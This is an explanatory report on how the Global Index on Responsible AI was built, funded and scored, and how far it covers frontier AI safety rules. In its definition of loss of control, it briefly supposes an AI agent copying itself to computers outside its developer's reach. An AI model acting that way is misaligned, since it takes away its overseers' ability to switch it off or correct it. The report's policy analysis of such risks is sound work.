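# The Global Index on Responsible AI and its treatment of frontier safety

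## The index, its makers and the risks from frontier models

The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) ranks countries by how far their laws, government activity and civil society protect human rights as the use of artificial intelligence spreads. The Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank in South Africa, produces it. The first edition came out in June 2024 and covers 138 countries; the second came out in July 2026 and covers 135. For both editions, researchers in each country gathered evidence, and the project's staff used it to score the country out of 100.

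GIRAI is a composite country index. Such an index scores every country on a set of measures and combines the scores, usually with weights, into a single number that ranks the countries. AI4D, the development programme to which GIRAI belongs, describes an index as "a research instrument designed to create a ranking system" against benchmarks that apply everywhere.

A country's score depends heavily on which items are on the list. A law that matches no item adds nothing to the score, however good it is, and a strong law under a broad heading may add little more than a weak one. The head of the Paris Peace Forum, which promotes international cooperation, had built an index before. In his foreword to *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024*, by Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2024), he wrote that all such methodologies are "more akin to the famous sausage factory than any scientific protocol", though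 he judged this one solid.

### From Research ICT Africa to the Global Center

The project is older than the Center. In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, the first set of global principles on the subject. Soon afterwards *Artificial intelligence carries a huge upside*, an article in The Conversation, announced an index that would track whether governments in more than 120 countries were putting such principles into practice. Research ICT Africa, a digital policy think tank, and a network called Data 4 Development were to lead the project, which would launch on the sidelines of the Summit for Democracy, an international forum on democracy and human rights.

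The article also argued that most initiatives for "ethical" or "responsible" AI offered technical solutions to social and political problems, were developed outside any human rights framework, and came largely from the global North. This criticism is relevant to frontier safety because much of what governments do about the most capable AI models is technical work in a few rich countries.

Rachel Adams, then at Research ICT Africa, led the project. In Research ICT Africa's *Designing a rights-based global index on responsible AI* (2022), she set out its premise that the world had the UNESCO principles and now needed information on how far countries were implementing them and what kept countries from protecting people against AI's risks to human rights and democratic freedoms.

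Accounts of the starting date differ. Global Affairs Canada's *Working with researchers to build a global index on responsible AI* dates the launch to December 2022, well after the announcement in The Conversation. The Center counts three years of work before June 2024, which fits the earlier start better, so December 2022 is probably when the Canadian funders launched the project publicly.

Adams and Fola Adeleke, a legal scholar, founded the Global Center on AI Governance in early 2024, according to the Center's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The index became one of its two flagship projects, alongside an observatory on responsible AI in Africa. The Center published the first edition on 13 June 2024, according to its *Statement Regarding Mapping Error in Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (2024). BIRN, a Balkan network of investigative reporters that contributed to the study, says the launch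 took place at a forum on digital development run by USAID, the US government's aid agency. For the second edition, AI4D's *Global Index on Responsible AI* describes a consortium of the Center, the East-West Management Institute and ten regional research hubs.

### Who paid for it

Most of the money for the first edition came from Canada. IDRC's *Global Index on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* records a grant of CAD 2,998,974 over 27 months from the International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Global Affairs Canada. IDRC is a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries, and Global Affairs Canada is the foreign ministry. The grant also paid for a programme of small grants for researchers in the global South, so not all of it went to the index. Adams and colleagues acknowledge an additional grant from USAID, and IDRC's *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls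 for better human rights protections* also lists support from France through the Paris Peace Forum.

The Global Center on AI Governance's own annual report gives a different list of backers for the first edition, omitting USAID and naming the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) alongside the Canadian backers. This may be because the FCDO helped pay for *Unpacking AI's Human Rights Challenges*, the Center's series of briefs that draws on the first edition's data. The acknowledgements in the 2024 index report match IDRC's account, and these two sources are the better guide to who funded the index itself.

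IDRC and the FCDO then became the main funders of the second edition. The press release for that edition, the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, also mentions money from the Government of Canada and a Latin American development bank, but does not mention USAID.

Meta and Google, which both develop advanced AI models, have paid for other work at the Center. Meta commissioned a study of AI in Africa and is on the Center's list of funders, and Google funded a short course on the economics of AI. Neither company appears among the funders of the index, but these ties are relevant to anyone using GIRAI to judge how well governments oversee such companies. They probably matter less than they would if the index graded the companies themselves. Adams and colleagues list "the actions or impacts of big tech and AI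 companies" among the things that GIRAI does not measure.

### Two editions where the plan called for three

Adams and colleagues announced an annual index, with six more editions to follow the first in time for the 2030 review of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They expected the second edition to cover what countries did between November 2023 and November 2024.

The second edition fell behind that schedule. Researchers began gathering evidence for it only in September 2025, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). The Center moved the cut-off to 30 September 2025 and released the results in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, the date Financial Nigeria reported. Under the annual plan, a third edition would have been due by then.

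A two-year gap is a minor problem for most of what GIRAI measures, but it matters more for rules on the most capable AI models, which are new and change quickly. A government that adopted such a rule in October 2025 could not get credit for it in the July 2026 ranking and will have to wait for the next edition.

### Who uses the results

The gaps in GIRAI's list of indicators matter because governments and other researchers use the index. The Center reports that Colombia's national AI policy and Kenya's AI strategy drew on its data, as did two other rankings, the Latin American AI index (ILIA) and Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index 2024*. For 2025 and 2026, the Center counts references to GIRAI in more than 30 publications, including work by the OECD and the governments of Australia and New Zealand.

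The Center also cites nine national reports on readiness for UNESCO's AI principles, from Kenya to Zimbabwe, that refer to GIRAI. These citations are weaker evidence of influence than they seem, because UNESCO had appointed the Center's own African observatory to lead the assessments in those nine countries. Use by other index makers is stronger evidence. It also means that a gap in GIRAI's indicators can carry over into rankings whose readers have never heard of GIRAI.

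### What "responsible AI" means here

Adams and colleagues define responsible AI as AI that people design, develop, deploy and govern "in a way that respects and protects all human rights". They must also uphold the principles of AI ethics at every stage of a system's life and throughout the chain of organisations that supply and use it. Under this definition, everyone in a country's AI ecosystem is responsible for the human, social and environmental effects of their decisions. AI must also be proportionate to its purpose and meet the technological needs of the people it is supposed to serve.

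This definition is broad enough to include large-scale dangers. An AI system that helped someone kill thousands of people would violate human rights on any reading, starting with the right to life, and "development" covers work inside a laboratory before anyone outside has used the model. But the definition does not distinguish between systems by capability. It covers a program that sorts welfare claims and a model that can write attack software in the same way, with no basis for examining the second more closely. Whether GIRAI does so anyway depends on its indicators. The first edition's indicators cover 19 thematic areas, and the second edition has a new set in five dimensions.

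The Global Center on AI Governance also works on AI safety. It and the University of Cape Town run an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which IDRC and the FCDO also fund. The Center's staff also led a paper on an African agenda for AI safety. The Center's summary of that paper lists the harms as disinformation, surveillance, bias, cybercrime, labour disruption, environmental damage and threats to critical sectors. Cybercrime and threats to critical sectors are close to the concerns of people who study the most advanced models. The other harms come from AI systems already in ordinary use, which are a reasonable priority for a think tank concerned with global inequality.

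### Frontier models and severe risks

A separate body of work starts from what the models can do. Its best-known survey is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 edition came out on 3 February. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts took part. The report covers the capabilities of general-purpose AI, the emerging risks, and the current state of risk management and safeguards, according to the press release in Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape* (2026).

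A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model can therefore be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next without changing. If a law uses a technical number to define which models it covers, lawmakers have to update that number as the frontier moves, or the law ends up covering the wrong models.

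Loss of control means a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. The difficulty of regaining control distinguishes it from other AI failures. A faulty algorithm that cuts off people's benefits does real harm, but an official can switch it off once somebody notices. If an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own) copied itself to computers outside its developer's reach, the developer could not simply switch it off.

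Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The system does what its user wants, so the danger comes from the user. The Global Center on AI Governance uses "misuse" in a different sense. When it reports credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 countries, it means practices such as surveillance. These can be grave abuses of rights, but a rule against them does little to stop a private group from using a model to design a pathogen.

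### The rules to look for

A frontier measure is a rule or public body aimed at severe risks from frontier models. Such measures come in several kinds:

- Capability thresholds: a regulator or developer fixes in advance a level of ability, such as real help in making a biological weapon, at which stricter duties begin.
- Dangerous-capability evaluations: testers try to find out, ideally before release, whether a model has reached such a level.
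- Security of model weights: the developer must protect the files of numbers that make up a trained model, since a thief who copies them can run the model without its safeguards.
- Serious-incident reporting: the developer must tell a public authority when something goes badly wrong, within a set time.
- Published safety frameworks: the developer must state openly which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
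- Independent audit: somebody outside the company checks whether it did what it promised.
- Power to halt a deployment: a public authority can stop a release, or order a model out of service.

Milder versions of several of these measures appear in ordinary AI law. Many rules require some kind of testing, and an incident-reporting duty might cover a biased hiring tool as well as a model that broke into a hospital's network. Whether something is a frontier measure depends on its aim, so the label "testing" or "audit" is not enough to classify it.

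GIRAI rates countries, so a developer's voluntary good conduct is unlikely to earn credit. The first edition does count companies among the "non-state actors" whose work on a subject can add to a country's score, which is slightly at odds with the statement that it does not measure what AI companies do. A law that requires good conduct from developers is much more likely to earn credit, as is a public institute that tests models. Could measures like these count in the index, and where?

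Knowing that the index covers frontier safety would not tell a reader much without knowing how specific its indicators are. Suppose one country requires developers to test whether frontier models could help with biological weapons, and another publishes general guidance on the accuracy of government chatbots. An indicator for dangerous-capability testing would distinguish the two countries. If the index instead counted both measures as evidence under one broad safety heading, the first country's law would contribute to its score, but a reader could not tell from the score alone which country had that law.

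## How human rights and ethics principles became areas of measurement

The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) derives its areas of measurement from human rights treaties and the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which governments had already agreed to. It turns what these documents would require of a country where people use AI into topics on which researchers can look for evidence. This matters for frontier safety because dangers that the documents cover only in general terms had no ready-made place among those topics.

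### From treaties to thematic areas

In her 2022 essay for Research ICT Africa, Adams called the first step codification. The team would set out human rights obligations next to widely accepted principles of AI ethics and derive benchmarks from both. These benchmarks are standards that apply to every country, such as having a procedure for people to seek redress when an AI system harms them. The duties came from human rights treaties, and the ethics principles added subjects specific to AI, such as whether anyone can explain a system's decision. The drafters of the main human rights covenants had no reason to consider such subjects in 1966.

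Adams planned to base the core of the method on the values, principles and policy areas of the UNESCO Recommendation, and the final list of thematic areas follows the Recommendation closely. Four of its ten principles became thematic areas under the same titles: Proportionality and Do No Harm, Human Oversight and Determination, Transparency and Explainability, and Responsibility and Accountability. The index also has counterparts to the Recommendation's policy areas on gender and culture, but the first edition has none for those on the environment and health.

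Adams said the team also used the Toronto Declaration (2018), on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning, a protocol on Indigenous peoples and AI, and a set of feminist principles. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Frameworks and Tools on Responsible AI* groups the documents that served as a "launchpad" under eleven headings, including gender, privacy, security and environmental impact. None of the headings is about catastrophic risk, though "Security" comes closest. The gap probably existed before anyone wrote an indicator, but a document under a broad heading such as "Responsible AI / ML" could still discuss severe risks. The team then tested its framework in 10 countries, according to the Paris Peace Forum, before the full study of 138.

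The right to work shows how a treaty right became an area of measurement. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR) protects this right, and GIRAI has a thematic area called Labour Protection and Right to Work, in which researchers looked for national measures that apply it to AI. Croatia's 2022 labour law amendment, which Adams and colleagues cite as a good example, gave workers rights over their data and guaranteed human involvement in automated decisions. They found frameworks in this area in 33 countries, of which only seven had enforceable laws. One could similarly connect the right to life to a rule that developers must test whether their models can help with biological weapons, but the team did not.

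Adams and colleagues name all 19 thematic areas in their 2024 report. *Strengthening AI governance*, a 2025 analysis of the first edition's data by Kumar, Upadhyay and Ramsamy, sorts 18 of them into the three dimensions. It leaves out Public Participation and Awareness, so the table gives that area its own row.

| Dimension | Thematic areas |
|---|---|
| Human Rights and AI | Bias and Unfair Discrimination; Children's Rights; Cultural and Linguistic Diversity; Data Protection and Privacy; Gender Equality; Labour Protection and Right to Work |
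| Responsible AI Governance | Access to Remedy and Redress; Human Oversight and Determination; Impact Assessments; National AI Policy; Proportionality and Do No Harm; Public Procurement; Responsibility and Accountability; Safety, Accuracy and Reliability; Transparency and Explainability |
| Responsible AI Capacities | Competition Authorities; International Cooperation; Public Sector Skills Development |
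| Dimension uncertain | Public Participation and Awareness |

The areas under Human Rights and AI cover the protection of particular groups, such as women, children and workers, or particular interests, such as privacy. None is dedicated to the right to life. Most of the governance areas are procedures or general principles, which a government could apply to a frontier model as well as to a welfare algorithm. If frontier measures count anywhere in the first edition, they are more likely to count in the governance areas.

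### The area that the team dropped

The team also described an area that is missing from the final list, responsible AI research and development. Adams and Stone (2025), in *Responsible AI R&D Thematic Area Narrative in English Arabic French Portuguese Spanish*, define this area as work by public or private bodies to explore new AI technologies in line with the principles of responsible AI. Researchers were to look for policies on how a country funds and conducts such research, government support for it through research networks, funds or competitions, and non-state actors who promoted it.

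The area had the same origins as the ones that were kept. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted AI Principles in 2019 that encourage governments to consider long-term public investment in research on trustworthy AI, including its hard technical problems. The UNESCO Recommendation also asks states to fund AI research or create incentives for it.

It would also have covered some frontier work. One of the draft's examples is research by SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control. With European Commission support, SIPRI studied how militaries could use AI in cyber systems and in systems related to nuclear forces, and how arms control could manage the risks. This is closer to catastrophic misuse than anything in the titles of the 19 areas. Public funding for research on the dangers of frontier models, such as the £100 million that the UK government committed to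 an AI taskforce in 2023, would probably also have counted.

Neither Adams and Stone nor the 2024 report gives a reason for dropping the area. One possible reason is that researchers would have struggled to separate it from ordinary industrial policy. The draft's example of a government action is the European Commission's 2020 investment of €1.5 billion in AI, which aimed to speed up its use by small businesses and others. By that standard, most public spending on AI would count as responsible AI research.

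### Why Adams chose human rights

Adams's main argument for basing an index on human rights is that governments have already accepted them. She writes that more than 170 countries have ratified the international bill of rights, which consists of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and two covenants, one on civil and political rights (the ICCPR) and one on economic, social and cultural rights (the ICESCR). Because most governments have endorsed these standards, it is harder for them to dismiss a low score on such an index as the opinion of foreign academics.

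This agreement is weaker in the United States and China, where most of the companies that build frontier models are based. The Declaration is not a treaty, so states ratify only the covenants. The United States has ratified the ICCPR but not the ICESCR, and China has done the reverse. The United States was also not a member of UNESCO when the member states adopted the Recommendation in 2021.

Human rights law places duties first on states, which suits an index of countries. In Adams's scheme for Research ICT Africa, governments put laws in place, monitor AI's effects on human rights and provide remedies for violations. Companies respect rights in their own work and throughout their supply chains, while civil society monitors governments and companies and presses for change. The first edition's split between government frameworks, government actions and non-state actors is close to this division.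 It also leaves room for frontier measures in principle, because a state can protect people from a private AI developer by legally requiring it to test for dangerous capabilities.

The duties go beyond avoiding harm. A government should not use AI to invade people's privacy, but Adams also wants AI to contribute to education and healthcare. This is why the list includes subjects such as public sector skills and linguistic diversity, which would seem out of place in a list of AI risks.

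### Judging countries by their resources

Adams wanted to avoid marking poor countries down for being poor, so she borrowed the principle of progressive realisation from the ICESCR. This principle requires a state to take steps towards the full realisation of economic and social rights, using the maximum of its available resources. A poor state that makes full use of its means, including foreign aid, can therefore meet its obligations even if it provides less than a rich state that falls short. A few minimum obligations, such as providing access to basic social security, apply immediately whatever a state's means.

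She planned to use the principle in two ways. The index would include indicators of process and capacity as well as outcomes, so that a country could earn credit for investing in data science programmes for women before the programmes had any effect. It would also score low-, middle- and high-resourced countries on separate scales.

The scoring that Adams and colleagues describe for the first edition does not use the tiers and puts all 138 countries on a single scale. LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024), from a Sri Lankan think tank that contributed to the study, still describes the method as meant to reflect differences in resources. But the main adjustment for national circumstances is a coefficient for factors such as the rule of law and government effectiveness. Kumar and colleagues report that it can cut a country's score to as little as a quarter of its original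 value. Poor countries tend to do worse on these measures, so the adjustment probably works against the aim Adams had in 2022.

Kumar and colleagues grouped the countries by level of development and found average scores of 64.16 for developed, 28.46 for developing and 2.86 for underdeveloped countries. The gap is consistent with a method that does not account for resources, but it does not prove this, since governments in countries with little AI may have done very little even for their means. Still, the score is a poor measure of a government's effort relative to its resources.

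Resource tiers might have made it easier to include frontier safety. The top tier could have included questions about testing frontier models without lowering the scores of countries that lack the means to do it. Wealth is an imperfect proxy for responsibility for frontier safety, though, because a rich country such as Norway can have no leading AI developer to regulate.

### How Adams answers the critics of human rights

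Much of the 2022 essay is about the weaknesses of human rights. Critics argue that rights are too broad and too hard to enforce, especially where a government has signed a treaty without writing it into national law. Adams replies that AI ethics has the same problem, since most of its standards are voluntary, and that the rights system at least builds on some 70 years of work on what duties mean. This answers the charge of vagueness better than the charge of weak enforcement. In the second edition of the Index, the Global Center on AI Governance found that 164 of 215 recent AI-related frameworks were non-binding.

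Companies are a harder problem for Adams, as she largely concedes, because human rights law has traditionally placed its duties on governments. She cites the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), which give companies a responsibility to respect rights, but adds that much more needs to be done to compel AI companies to act responsibly. Her example of a company that was difficult to hold to account abroad is Facebook, for its role in the Myanmar genocide. Her idea of the harms that technology companies can contribute to therefore included mass killing, even though the first edition did not go on to measure what AI companies do.

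Postcolonial scholars object that human rights have a Western history and rest on assumptions about who counts as human. Adams responds mostly by describing how the team would work. People from the global South would lead the project, and the team would consult women's rights groups, Indigenous scholars of AI and human rights advocates. When the project was announced in 2021, Paula Ricaurte, a Mexican professor and member of a feminist AI network, called for it to address violence and unequal power, including the working conditions of people who label distressing images to train AI.

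Gender Equality, Labour Protection and Right to Work, and Cultural and Linguistic Diversity clearly reflect concerns like these. This kind of consultation works well for finding harms that people already experience, but less well for finding harms that nobody has experienced yet. The groups that Adams planned to consult also do not include specialists in biological weapons or in testing advanced models.

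### Five dimensions in 2026

The Global Center on AI Governance updated the framework for the second edition after consulting regional experts, partly to better reflect current policy debates. It then validated the result with civil society organisations that work on human rights in digital settings. The new dimensions are Trust and Safety, Labour and Skills, Inclusion and Diversity, Ethics and Sustainability, and AI Use in Public Service Delivery.

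In the second edition, human rights no longer have their own dimension, and the Center describes all five dimensions as linked to human rights. Labour now shares a dimension with skills. Public services have their own dimension, and the Center criticizes governments for regulating private AI while often failing to disclose or monitor the systems they use themselves. The second edition also has indicators for AI's environmental effects and for public disclosure of government algorithms, neither of which was a thematic area in 2024.

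The name "Trust and Safety" is only weak evidence that the category includes frontier measures, because technology companies use the same phrase for the teams that deal with abuse and harmful content on their platforms.

The Center cites the UNESCO Recommendation and the OECD AI Principles as commitments behind the indicators. Governments revised the OECD principles in May 2024, within the second edition's evidence window. The principles now call for ways to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. An indicator based on that passage would come close to measuring safeguards against loss of control, which is a frontier safety concern.

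Adams and colleagues had also promised in 2024 that the second edition would add an area on people with disabilities and assess how countries respond to "frontier technologies, such as generative AI". The training that the Center gave its researchers in September 2025 included disability rights. "Frontier technologies" here means new technology in general, so a rule about chatbots in schools would qualify. None of the indicators that the Center names in its press release is about frontier models.

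### Whether a rights basis must leave out catastrophe

The right to life is the best reason to think that a rights-based index could cover catastrophic risk. Article 6 of the ICCPR protects this right, and the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, interpreted the article in General Comment 36 (2018). In the Committee's view, a state's duty extends to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and a state can violate it even if nobody dies. States must also take reasonable measures against threats from private individuals and companies, provided the measures do not place a disproportionate burden on the state. The Committee also wrote that states must act to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to non-state actors.

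On the Committee's reasoning, a government that can foresee that a company's model might help somebody make a biological weapon should take reasonable measures against this, such as requiring the company to test for that ability before release. The argument applies only if the threat is foreseeable. Catastrophic misuse fits fairly well, since governments already treat access to the means of making such weapons as a danger, and the *International AI Safety Report* makes it hard for them to claim they didn't know. Loss of control fits less well, because it has no large-scale precedent and experts disagree about how likely it is. A government could more plausibly call that threat speculative.

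The team could therefore have derived an area on catastrophic risk from the same body of law as the others, but it does not follow that they had to. An index cannot cover every right, and the Committee's general comments are authoritative but do not bind states as a treaty does. China is also not a party to the ICCPR.

Human rights law works best for people who can point to a harm. In 1995, residents of French Polynesia complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that French nuclear tests in the Pacific threatened their right to life. The Committee declared the complaint inadmissible the following year because the residents had not shown that the tests had already affected their rights or were about to. A complaint today about an AI model that might one day cause a disaster would probably fail for the same reason.

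Rights are also hard to use for weighing a small chance of an enormous harm. The principles that Adams adopted for Research ICT Africa include "no trade-off between rights", although she also wants the index to draw on case law about balancing them. Policy on extreme risks involves many trade-offs. For example, a rule that makes developers monitor users for signs of weapons work protects lives but reduces privacy. The remedies that Adams considers essential are also of little use after a catastrophe that leaves no working courts or no survivors.

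These are good objections to relying on courts and individual complaints, but they apply less to an index, because a researcher can record whether a country has a rule without finding a victim. GIRAI already scores impact assessments, which are supposed to catch harm in advance. The second edition also scores frameworks on AI's environmental effects, where much of the harm is diffuse and lies in the future. Only 27% of countries have such a framework, so rarity alone does not keep a subject out. Frontier measures are rarer still, however. A fair practical reason to leave them out, unrelated to human rights, is that most governments would learn little about their own performance from an indicator on which nearly every country scored zero.

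The team's interest in present harms explains the list better than its choice of human rights does. In a footnote to her essay, Adams set aside the question of whether robots should have rights or responsibilities because it was still conceptual and did not immediately affect anyone's enjoyment of human rights. Anyone who applied the same test to loss of control in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, would very likely have set it aside too, though Adams was not writing about catastrophic risk.

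## How evidence was gathered and which countries were covered

For the first edition of GIRAI, one researcher in each of 138 countries filled in the same questionnaire. According to Adams and colleagues, it had 1,862 questions, which is 98 for each of the 19 thematic areas. Since the areas had equal numbers of questions, they probably shared a template, and researchers probably answered much the same questions about AI safety as about gender equality. A shared template makes the areas easy to compare, but it leaves little room for questions that apply only to frontier models, such as whether a government has set a capability threshold.

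### From questionnaire to approved answer

Regional hubs, mostly universities and civil society organisations, recruited and trained the researchers. Kumar and colleagues count 11 hubs, while IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia’s Results* (2024) gives 16. IDFI, a Georgian organisation that works on freedom of information, was the hub for 12 countries in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. The 2024 index report also lists 16 collaborating organisations, though some may have had other roles.

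Each researcher received a handbook that defined the main terms, gave examples of qualifying evidence and explained how to find it. The team also wrote a definition of each thematic area. One of these, *Safety Accuracy and Reliability Thematic Area Narrative* (Adams and Stone, 2025), appeared in five languages, including Arabic and Spanish. The researchers then answered the questions in an online survey tool developed by the World Bank. They chose from fixed answers and had to support each choice with evidence.

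The hubs checked the results first. LIRNEasia, which supervised 15 Asian countries, approved or rejected each questionnaire using guidelines for team leaders. Reviewers then commented on the approved questionnaires, and LIRNEasia worked with the researchers to respond. According to Kumar and colleagues, a board of external reviewers and the core research team took part in the review.

This process is fairly thorough, but it is better at catching wrong answers than overlooked documents. A reviewer can open a document and see that it doesn't support the answer, but would need to know the country's policy almost as well as the researcher to notice that a document was missing. One person also had to cover the whole United States government, with its many agencies, just as one person covered a small country. Rules on frontier models are technical and often sit inside longer documents, so a researcher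 whose expertise is in human rights or digital policy could easily miss them.

Kumar and colleagues warn that an index based on public information may reward governments more for being transparent than for governing AI well. Some government work on severe risks is classified, especially where it concerns weapons or cyberattacks. A state that secretly tested whether models could help people make biological weapons would get no credit, because the researcher would have no evidence to submit.

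The published totals leave the amount of data unclear. Digital Government's *Netherlands Takes First Place in the Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024), a Dutch government page, reports more than two million data points. But 138 researchers who each answered 1,862 questions would produce only about 257,000 answers. The Dutch figure must include something besides answers, perhaps the details of each piece of evidence.

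### The three pillars of the first edition

The questions covered three pillars in each of 19 thematic areas, which accounts for the 57 indicators in the Paris Peace Forum's *The largest study on responsible AI is out* (2024).

Government frameworks are national or federal laws, regulations, policies, strategies and guidelines that address AI in a thematic area. Georgia's main framework was an order by the president of its central bank on managing the risks of statistical, AI and machine-learning models. The order applies only to banking and finance, yet according to IDFI it addressed five of the nine areas in the Responsible AI Governance dimension, as well as bias and discrimination. (IDFI also counts seven areas under Human Rights and AI, one more than Kumar and colleagues list, so Public Participation and Awareness probably belongs there.)

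One document can therefore count in many areas. A law requiring frontier developers to test their models, report incidents and publish safety frameworks could earn credit under several headings, even if none of them was about frontier models.

A framework does not have to mention AI by name. Georgia's data protection law gives people the right to contest decisions made by "automatic means", and IDFI treats this as a framework because the phrase covers AI. General laws against biological weapons or computer break-ins, which apply whether or not the offender uses AI, are a less clear case. The definition requires a framework to address the implications of AI, so I would not expect these laws to count, although they are among the main legal barriers to catastrophic misuse.

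Government actions are either steps a national government takes to develop or carry out a framework, or its own initiatives in the same area. In June 2023, for example, Singapore's communications minister announced the AI Verify Foundation, which brings together open-source developers to build tools for testing AI systems. A public institute that tests frontier models would also fit this definition, whether or not a law backs it.

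Non-state actors are universities, civil society organisations and companies that work on a thematic area within the country. In the United States, for example, the Algorithmic Justice League, a research and advocacy group, produced a report on "bug bounties", which are payments software companies make to hackers who find security flaws. The group proposed similar payments for people who find bias and other harms in AI systems. Across all countries, the researchers found more than 500 universities, 400 civil society organisations and 350 private-sector actors with relevant activities.

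Countries can do well on one pillar and badly on another. Adams and colleagues found that Japan scored fairly low on frameworks and high on actions, while Slovenia did the reverse, though their overall scores were similar. A government that dealt with frontier risk through a well-funded institute could therefore earn credit without passing a law, but readers would have to check its pillar scores to see which approach it had taken.

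### Binding law and softer instruments

Adams and colleagues count both an act of parliament and a ministry's voluntary advice as frameworks, but they distinguish enforceable laws from strategies, policies and guidelines "with limited enforceability". Greece's Law 4961/2022, which is enforceable, requires employers to assess the impact of AI they use in hiring and evaluation, and the labour inspectorate can penalise those that do not comply. South Korea's national guidelines on AI ethics, which call for disadvantaged people to have access to AI, are in the second group.

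The Global Center on AI Governance similarly divides frameworks into binding and non-binding in the second edition. It classes 78% of cases in the global South as non-binding, compared with 42% in the global North. A "case" is one country with a framework on one indicator, so a document like the Georgian order would produce several cases. In Africa, the non-binding group includes draft policies, so a government can get some recognition before it has adopted anything.

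Binding laws can differ in strength. One might require a developer to publish a safety framework, whatever it contains, while another might require independent tests and let a regulator block the release. Adams and colleagues state that the first edition does not measure the quality of the frameworks it counts, so its binding category would not distinguish between these two laws.

### The 2026 collection

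The Center recruited researchers for the second edition through an open call, which drew more than 1,000 applicants. It hired one local expert in each of 135 countries, with country research coordinators and global reviewers to support and check their work. It also simplified the review, according to its annual report.

The questionnaire probably became much shorter. The Center's press release gives more than 68,000 data points, or roughly 500 per country, and its annual report gives more than 100,000, or about 740 per country. Even the higher figure is well below the 1,862 questions each researcher answered for the first edition, although the Center may not have counted data points the same way both times.

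The pillars also changed and are now AI Policy, Civil Society Engagement and Enabling Conditions. AI Policy covers laws, regulations and policies together with their implementation, so it includes most of what the first edition split between government frameworks and government actions. Evidence of implementation can be an institution, an oversight mechanism, a budget, a technical standard, a monitoring system or a public consultation. The Center found such evidence in only 55% of cases where a framework was active.

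A duty to test for dangerous capabilities does little unless a public body has the staff and money to check the results. Researchers now look for signs of these resources, which is an improvement for anyone interested in frontier safety. Government activity also seems to count even where there is no framework. For example, the Center found frameworks on AI literacy in 71 countries but some activity in 106.

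Civil Society Engagement replaces the pillar on non-state actors. The Center's press release does not define the new Enabling Conditions pillar, but the name resembles the "enabling environment" that the first edition's coefficients accounted for, which included factors such as freedom of expression and association. If the new pillar covers the same factors, it describes a country's general political conditions and has little to do with AI developers.

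### Which countries are in the index

The first edition covers 138 countries, of which 41, or about 30%, are in Africa. The others are in Europe, North America, Asia and Oceania, the Middle East, South and Central America, and the Caribbean. The second edition covers 135 countries, of which 39 are in Africa. The United Nations has 193 members, so each edition leaves out more than 50 states.

According to IDFI, Russia and Turkey are the most notable countries missing from the first edition. Russia's absence matters for questions about surveillance or military AI, but less for questions about frontier developers, because large models from Russian companies such as Sber and Yandex are generally well behind those of the American and Chinese leaders.

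The second edition covers the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. It also covers the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and France, where Mistral is based, although it is debatable whether Mistral's models are close enough to the frontier to count. The first edition also covered the United States. It almost certainly covered China, because Adams and colleagues give the population of the countries scoring 75 or below as about 7 billion, which is more than the world's population without China.

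The index therefore includes the countries that matter most for frontier development. But even if all four count as hosts, the other 131 countries in the second edition have no frontier developer to regulate. Someone comparing how governments oversee these companies would learn more from a close study of those four countries than from a survey of all 135.

Adams and colleagues set out to fill gaps in the data on Africa, South and Central America, Asia, the Middle East and the Caribbean, so it makes sense that they included 41 African countries. It would be unfair to criticise them for not designing a study of the regulators of a few companies.

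Wide coverage makes sense even for frontier safety, because severe risks do not stay in the countries where companies train their models. A criminal in one country could use a model trained in another to attack a hospital in a third. Governments of countries without a developer can still require companies that sell models there to report serious incidents, or prepare defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks. A survey of 135 countries would be a good way to find out which governments had done so, if the researchers included questions about these measures.

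### What companies do does not count

The first edition leaves out the conduct of AI companies, so a country's ranking does not depend on whether its developers test models carefully before release. Adams and colleagues also do not assess whether people design and use AI systems according to responsible AI standards, so the first edition can show that a government has a rule but not that any company follows it.

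Keeping company conduct out of a country index is reasonable, since a country's score would otherwise depend partly on which companies had their headquarters there. But the exclusion leaves a large gap in the index's coverage of frontier safety, because developers make many of the most important decisions, including which dangers to test for and when to delay a release.

Counting companies among the non-state actors is less contradictory than it looks if researchers recorded only that a company had an initiative in a thematic area and did not judge its overall record. A developer with an AI safety programme could then earn its country some credit even if its models were poorly secured.

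The second edition seems to keep the exclusion. None of the findings the Center announced concerns the conduct of individual developers, and the name of the Civil Society Engagement pillar suggests that company initiatives may no longer count. If so, the index now covers even less of what developers do. The new evidence on implementation comes closest to covering their conduct, since a regulator's monitoring system could reveal whether companies comply, but the index would credit the government for having the system.

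### State and city laws do not count

The first edition counts only national or federal instruments as frameworks. This rule is practical, because one researcher could hardly search the laws of all 50 American states as well as federal law. It is also reasonable for most of the thematic areas. For example, a state law on hiring algorithms protects only workers in that state, so giving the whole country credit for it would be misleading.

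With frontier models, however, a law can affect people everywhere if it applies where the developer works. Several of the leading American developers are in California, which has its own law on frontier models. A company that changes how it tests a model to comply with Californian law will usually release the same model in the rest of the world. Under the 2024 definition, the United States would get no credit for such a law. The definition also affects China, where Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted AI regulations in 2022.

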